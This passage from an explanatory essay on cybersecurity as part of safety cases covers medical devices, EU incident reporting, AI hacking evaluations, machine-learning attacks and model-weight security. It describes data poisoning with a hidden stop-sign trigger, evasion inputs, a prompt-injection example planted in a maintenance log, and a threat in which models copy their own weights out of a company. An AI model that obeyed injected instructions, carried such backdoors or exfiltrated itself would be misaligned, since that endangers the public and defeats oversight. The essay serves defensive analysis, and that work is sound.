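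The FDA approved the update and advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. It left the choice of whether to install the update to doctors and patients, who were to discuss it at their next regular visit. I think that was right, since the regulator could judge the firmware but only the doctor knew how much life a particular device had left. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?*, only about a quarter of 10,854 patients in one study accepted the update, and only 3.9% of 155 in a Canadian study. By late 2019, when they had much better data, Abbott and the FDA were recommending the update for all eligible patients.

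Regulators also have to decide when to tell patients. *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?* (Zeitler and Kramer, 2021) reports that patients want to hear about a threat as soon as someone identifies it, even if there is no fix. After the 2016 reports, the FDA waited until it could announce the patch for the home transmitter. Waiting avoids alarming people who can do nothing and may keep details from attackers, but it makes less sense when the flaw is already public.

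### One incident, several reports

An attack that hurts someone is both a security breach and a safety event, and different authorities want to know about each. Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in a networked robot at a factory in the EU, and the robot injures a worker. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules overlap with older duties:

| Who reports | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
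| Robot's manufacturer | A flaw that attackers are exploiting | Cybersecurity authorities, through an EU platform | First warning within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Employer | An injury at work | The national authority for workplace safety | Depends on national law |
| Employer, if the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law covers it | A significant cyber incident | The national cybersecurity authority | First warning within 24 hours |

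From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require the manufacturer to tell product-safety authorities immediately if the robot presents a risk to people.

None of these reports replaces the others. The workplace inspector wants to know how the worker got hurt and whether it could happen again, while the cybersecurity authority wants details of the flaw so that it can warn other users of the same robot.

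It can be difficult to recognise that a safety event is also an attack. A maintenance team may blame a faulty sensor on Friday night and find on Monday that someone had changed the robot's speed limit. Bakas advises companies to define in advance what counts as being "aware", and to name a person who can start the 24-hour reporting clock at any time. Bakas says that if a customer tells an account manager about an attack, the company counts as aware, even if its security team hasn't been told. The reporting duty applies to products sold years ago, and the fine for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

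Accident investigators should therefore be able to contact that person directly. They also need an agreement with the security team about preserving evidence. Security staff may want to wipe and restart the controller, which could destroy the only record of what the intruder did, so somebody should copy its memory and logs first.

### When an assumption about attackers expires

A safety case can also become invalid even if no one has found a new flaw in the system, because attackers can become more capable. In the pacemaker advisory, ICS-CERT assumed that an attacker would need to be nearby and highly skilled. Radio range changes slowly, but AI is making the necessary skill much easier to acquire.

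The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Unlike in earlier tests, the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. It spent five months building the network with a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

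The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' use for hacking. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So the $168 is not the price of breaking into a real company with the public version.

The safeguards may not be reassuring for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. Such models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones in an earlier, easier test by the AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If the same gap held here, attackers could have this capability without safeguards around the middle of 2027. The institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the most recent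 jumps.

The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks by criminals since September, but none exploited new weaknesses, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

A duty holder should start with every claim that depends on attackers lacking the means or skill to succeed, such as a railway's claim that only a government could break into its signalling. The railway should check whether a criminal with a few hundred dollars and a capable AI model could now do it. The duty holder should also recheck security levels that engineers based on an attacker's resources and know-how, and decisions that a measure such as round-the-clock monitoring would cost too much for the risk it removes.

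The company should check the boundary between the office network and the plant especially carefully. If the safety case assumes that intruders will rarely get through the office network, the company should now assume that they have, and find out what would stop them next. Claims that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as those that rely on a relief valve or a physical key, need less work.

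Reviews may also have to be more frequent. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, the length would grow about sixfold between annual reviews and about 200-fold in three years. The institute doesn't offer the trend as a forecast, and longer tasks don't translate directly into more accidents, but a three-year-old description of the attacker is probably out of date.

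The December test provides much less evidence about industrial equipment. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the target as an enterprise network. Breaking into one may give an attacker a route towards a plant, but the test didn't measure whether a model could rewrite a safety controller, keep operators from noticing and cause a dangerous rise in pressure. An attacker would also have to understand the industrial process to do that, and the people behind Triton made a mistake even after months inside the plant.

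Some evidence comes from a simulated industrial control system that the institute calls Cooling Tower. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the simulation. The institute later reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. That network had no defenders either, and no real furnace or tank was at risk.

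The December test had no security team defending the network, which may be the most realistic part of the experiment for the many plants where nobody watches the control network at night. Equipment at these plants is also often older and weaker than the network in the test, so the absence of defenders is little reason for comfort.

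## Applying the claim to machine learning and general-purpose AI

A programmer who writes a shutdown rule can point to the line of code that shuts the valve. With machine learning, a developer shows a program many examples, such as photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training process adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers mostly match the marks. The resulting model has no line of code that defines a pedestrian. In a paper for aviation regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

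If a safety function uses a model, an engineer tracing the function's dependencies has to go back further than usual, to the training data, the people who labelled it and the computers that did the training, even if none of them is connected to the finished product.

### Training data, misleading inputs and updates

Someone who can alter the training data can change how a car behaves without going near it. Engineers call this data poisoning. Suppose a contractor adds a small yellow square to a few hundred photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The model may learn to read ordinary stop signs correctly but treat any stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. Testers who don't know about the square won't include it in their tests. If the model reads 30,000 test signs without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, but only for signs like those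 in the test.

An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and craft an input that it gets wrong. Engineers call this evasion. The input may look almost normal to a person, because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the model's output. As a simplified example, suppose a detector multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by one unit mostly cancels out, typically changing the total by about 0.01 × √100,000 ≈ 3. An attacker who knows the weights can also move each pixel by one unit, but always in the direction that raises the total, which changes it by 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. Real models are more complicated, so the factor of about 300 doesn't carry over to them, but tests with rain, dirt and random noise are still weak evidence of how a model performs under attack.

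Attackers don't always need to know a model's weights to mislead it. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker feeds a model carefully chosen inputs and learns from its outputs how to mislead it. Evasion may not require breaking into a system either. A sticker on a stop sign can cause a model to give the wrong answer even though the camera is genuine and the data reach the model unaltered.

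Updates are the third difficulty. When a developer retrains a model to recognise cyclists better, most of the weights may change, and the model may get worse at recognising something else. The design documents and the connections to other parts stay the same, so an engineer who reviews only those would see no change. A signature on the update shows who issued the file but not how the car will behave. A safety case must therefore identify the exact version of the weights, and engineers must repeat the relevant tests whenever the weights change.

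### A research vehicle and its camera

The University of York's *Impact of security on safety*, part of its guidance on robots and autonomous systems, asks engineers to identify how security threats could affect safety at all stages of assurance. In the practical guidance that goes with it, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher describe their analysis of a self-driving research vehicle.

The vehicle's safety analysis used a hazard and operability study (Hazop), a method from the chemical industry. In a Hazop, a team goes through the connections in a design one by one and asks what would happen if the data were missing, late or wrong. For this vehicle, the team also considered malicious causes. They assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle, because once a vehicle is on sale, anyone can buy one and practise on it. With this assumption, they did not have to estimate how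 likely an attack was.

If a hardware fault or an attack made the camera feed fail, the cruise control would fail too and the vehicle would make an emergency stop. The team counted frequent emergency stops as one of the hazards, even though stopping looks like a safe response. They recommended checking that the feed is live and the picture is good enough.

The parts without machine learning were vulnerable too. An attacker who sent false data to the planner, which sets the vehicle's speed, could make the vehicle hit an obstacle that its laser scanners had already detected. The attacker could also trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

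The recommended camera checks are useful but would miss many attacks on a learned component. The first and last rows of this table come from the study, except for the suggested limits on harm. The other rows are illustrative.

| Where the attacker acts | Example | Would the camera checks notice? | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera feed | Cut it off | Yes | Slowing down gradually, using the other sensors |
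| Camera feed | Replace it with a clear recording | Probably not | Comparing it with the laser scanners |
| The road | Put a sticker on a stop sign | No | A stored map that shows the stop sign |
| Training data | Teach the model the yellow square | No | Control over who can change the data, and a search for hidden triggers |
| Update | Install altered weights | No | A signature and repeated driving tests |
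| Planner | Send a false target speed | No | A separate speed limit near obstacles |

The study is limited as evidence about cars on sale because the vehicle wasn't built to any automotive standard, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect commercial vehicles to be better protected. They also warn that developers of autonomous vehicles may get the functions working first and add security later. Adding security late could be particularly costly for a learned component, because if nobody controlled who labelled the early data, the company may have to discard it and retrain the model.

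### The EU's requirements for high-risk AI

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means withstanding errors and faults, which developers can achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, protection must address data poisoning, tampering with ready-made models used in training, inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

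According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

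The AI Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, but legislators have to take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. Article 15 will therefore affect the stop-sign detector mainly through the rules for approving vehicles, and a manufacturer can't assume that its deadline is either 2027 or 2028.

The standard meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15, *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released it for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish it in January 2027. It organises the work by type of attack, and developers are expected to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. They also have to decide how much the attacker in their tests knows about the model. The pixel calculation shows that this choice matters a great deal.

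The draft states that nobody can eliminate these risks completely, and a developer may use other measures if it can justify them. The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI. For the research vehicle, it would apply to the yellow square but not to the false message sent to the planner, which ordinary security standards would cover. The vehicle's safety argument still has to address both.

### AI in industrial control

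The most direct advice for industrial plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries issued together in December 2025. The guidance is voluntary. It uses "safety" on its own to mean functional safety, which is a useful clarification because AI companies also use the word for many other things, including whether a chatbot is polite.

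The agencies distinguish between predictive models, which a plant may already use to spot a failing pump, and large language models, the kind behind chatbots. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, mainly because these models are unreliable and can make up plausible answers. Models have improved in the year since the guidance was published, but a more accurate model could still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. For example, an attacker might add a false entry to the petrol tank's maintenance log, instructing an assistant to describe the high-level alarm as a known fault.

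Most of the advice treats a model as something that may fail, for whatever reason:

- Send data out of the plant to the model, without giving the model a permanent way back in.
- Limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, and use other sensors to check its output.
- Set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual operation.
- Ask suppliers what AI their equipment contains, whether it needs an internet connection and how to turn it off.

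These measures would limit the harm from a poisoned model as well as from a merely bad one. The fallback to conventional controls is the most important because it may still work against an unforeseen attack, provided those controls don't rely on the same corrupted readings.

The agencies also want operators to compare the false alarm rate with how often real problems occur. Suppose a model checks the tank's readings every minute and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, or about 53 times a year. If a real problem occurs every two years, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. An attacker could make this worse by feeding the model slightly odd readings until the operators stop paying attention.

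### Whether aviation's AI standards now cover attacks

In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association, the US industry's trade association, warned that the draft standards for AI in aviation covered unintentional errors but not attacks. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) argued that existing security standards might protect a model's software on the aircraft, but that current guidance offered no protection against data poisoning. The association wanted the gap closed in the first issue of the new standard. Employees of manufacturers such as Boeing, GE Aerospace and Honeywell wrote the paper. These companies need a standard to get their products approved, so they had no reason to invent a problem that could delay it.

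The standards bodies have started work on security, but the first issue of their standard apparently won't cover it. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard, presented *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) with information security explicitly out of scope. They had approved a new security subgroup the month before, but it had not yet finished its terms of reference. They were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December, and lists a separate report on information security concerns with the same target. That report can help applicants know what to look for, but it won't give them a standard they can show they have met.

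The draft does limit what an attacker could achieve. It excludes models that keep learning in service, so nobody can retrain a model through the inputs it receives in flight, and it excludes the functions whose failure would be most serious. But one of the slides describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". An evasion attack doesn't fit this division well, because a model can pass every test of its intended function and still misread an input designed to cause an error.

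European regulators have gone further than the standards bodies. EASA's 2024 concept paper asks applicants to identify AI-specific security risks that could affect safety, document how they will reduce those risks, and verify that the measures work. It suggests, for example, testing for hidden triggers before a model enters service. The agency found no protective measures proven effective in all cases, so it wants systems to fail safely even under a new kind of attack. It also expects a model's protection to degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology, a reason to review the safety case more often.

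The concept paper isn't binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a position paper from European and international pilots' associations, names adversarial inputs, data poisoning and compromised suppliers among the risks. As a further safeguard, it demands that pilots be able to override any automation that receives AI output. An override is valuable if the pilot notices the error in time, but the effects of a skilled attack may look normal on the display. An override also can't be the last safeguard for every future aircraft. EASA (2026) has extended its draft guidance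 to advanced automation in which the human user may not be present.

### Stolen or altered weights

For a general-purpose model, the claim that an insecure system isn't safe takes another form. These models can write code, answer questions about chemistry and do many other tasks, and some of those tasks could help a criminal. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block certain questions and answers, and watch for suspicious accounts. The argument about the petrol tank then becomes:

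1. Safeguards prevent the model from helping someone cause serious harm.
2. The safeguards work only while the developer controls the weights and the computers that run them.
3. An attacker can copy or alter the weights.
4. No independent barrier remains.
5. So tests of the model with its safeguards no longer put an upper bound on the risk.

The second premise is strong. The filters and account monitoring run on the developer's computers, so a thief who copies the weights does not get either one. The model's refusals are trained into its weights, but a thief can remove them by retraining the model, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

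The fourth premise depends on both the harm and the model. Someone who wants to make a weapon still needs materials, equipment and time, and a supplier may refuse to sell to them. If a model is not capable enough to help, stealing it makes no difference, and it resembles the infusion pump with a mechanical stop.

Theft of a powerful model differs from most attacks on plants because the loss of confidentiality may itself be the safety failure. An intruder who copies a refinery's control program hasn't yet endangered anyone, and the CAA could reasonably treat confidentiality as secondary in its guidance on cloud computing. A degraded mode doesn't help against model theft, because the stolen copy will keep running even if the developer shuts down every computer it owns.

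Altering a model's weights is closer to what happened at the Saudi plant, where intruders rewrote the safety controllers. An employee or intruder who can change the weights could weaken the model's refusals or add a hidden trigger that affects every company using it.

Because a model's weights are large, developers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the secure network. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (an invented but plausible size). At a gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours. If the only link out is limited to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about nine days, which gives the security team much more time to notice. Anthropic has used limits of this kind since 2025. A limit works against both skilled and unskilled attackers, but a thief might weaken or avoid it by compressing the file, reconfiguring the link or carrying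 out a disk.

### What three sets of rules require

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. European Parliament researchers point out that this doesn't give them the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised European standard would. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for these models.

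The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people.

| Rule | What the developer must do about weights | When it must report an incident | Status in December 2026 |
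|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | State which attackers its security should stop, and protect the weights against them | Within 5 days for a serious security breach, including theft of weights | Voluntary, but supports binding duties |
| SB 53 | Describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft and alteration, and follow the framework | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
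| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, after amendments | Within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

All three rules put security inside the document in which a company explains how it manages the dangers of its models. EN 50129, the railway signalling standard, takes a similar approach. The EU code comes closest to good safety practice because it requires the company to consider what its models can do when choosing which attacker to resist. Its list of threats includes insiders and models that copy their own weights out of the company.

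None of the three sets a minimum level of security that an inspector could check. The American research institute RAND has proposed five security levels for model weights, from level 1, meant to stop amateurs, to level 5, meant to stop the most capable governments, but a company can comply without saying which level it aims for. SB 53 requires companies to keep their promises, which gives them some reason to promise little.

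A more serious gap is that California's SB 53 counts theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovers a theft before anyone gets hurt may have no duty under the law to report it, even though a warning would be most useful then. The Saudi plant wasn't safe while the Triton intruders had access to its safety system, even though nobody got hurt. The EU code is better here because it covers the breach itself.

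### Where the analogy with plants and aircraft fails

A safety case needs a stated use and environment, but a general-purpose model has neither, since the same model may help a student with homework and an engineer with the control logic of a furnace. Its developer can argue that the model won't give much help with a particular weapon, but has no complete list of hazards. The engineer's employer has such a list for the furnace and has to make the safety argument for it.

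Harm can also come from use that the developer permits. In an industrial plant, dangerous commands generally come from people who shouldn't be giving them or from staff who make a mistake. A model's developer sells access to strangers, and a poisoner and a pharmacology student may ask identical questions. If the model answers both, the poisoner gets the information without breaking into anything. Some users craft requests to defeat the safeguards, which can reasonably be called a security failure, but better protection of the model's weights wouldn't stop them.

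Suppose a model has 100 million users, one in a million of them tries each week to use it for serious harm, and the safeguards stop 99% of those attempts. With these invented figures, one attempt a week still succeeds, even if the model's weights are perfectly secure. The developer could reduce that number with better filters, stricter checks on customers or a less capable model.

The analogy fails most clearly for open-weight models, because nobody can keep weights confidential once a developer has published them for anyone to download. A manufacturer can recall a car or update a pacemaker, but a developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or make those people install a fix. SB 53 asks companies to secure only unreleased weights. The EU code likewise exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available to download. This exemption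 makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it also means that each open release can lower the protection that other models need.

Openly publishing a model's weights has benefits, including scrutiny by outside researchers. However, Kerckhoffs's principle does not support the practice, because the principle relies on a secret key. Open weights have no such key, and users can remove the safeguards themselves.

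Releasing a model's weights doesn't always make it unsafe. A small model that translates recipes is no danger to anyone, however many people copy it. For a more capable model, the developer needs a safety argument that still holds after someone has removed all the safeguards. The developer has to test the model without safeguards before release, because it can't take the weights back if the result is bad.
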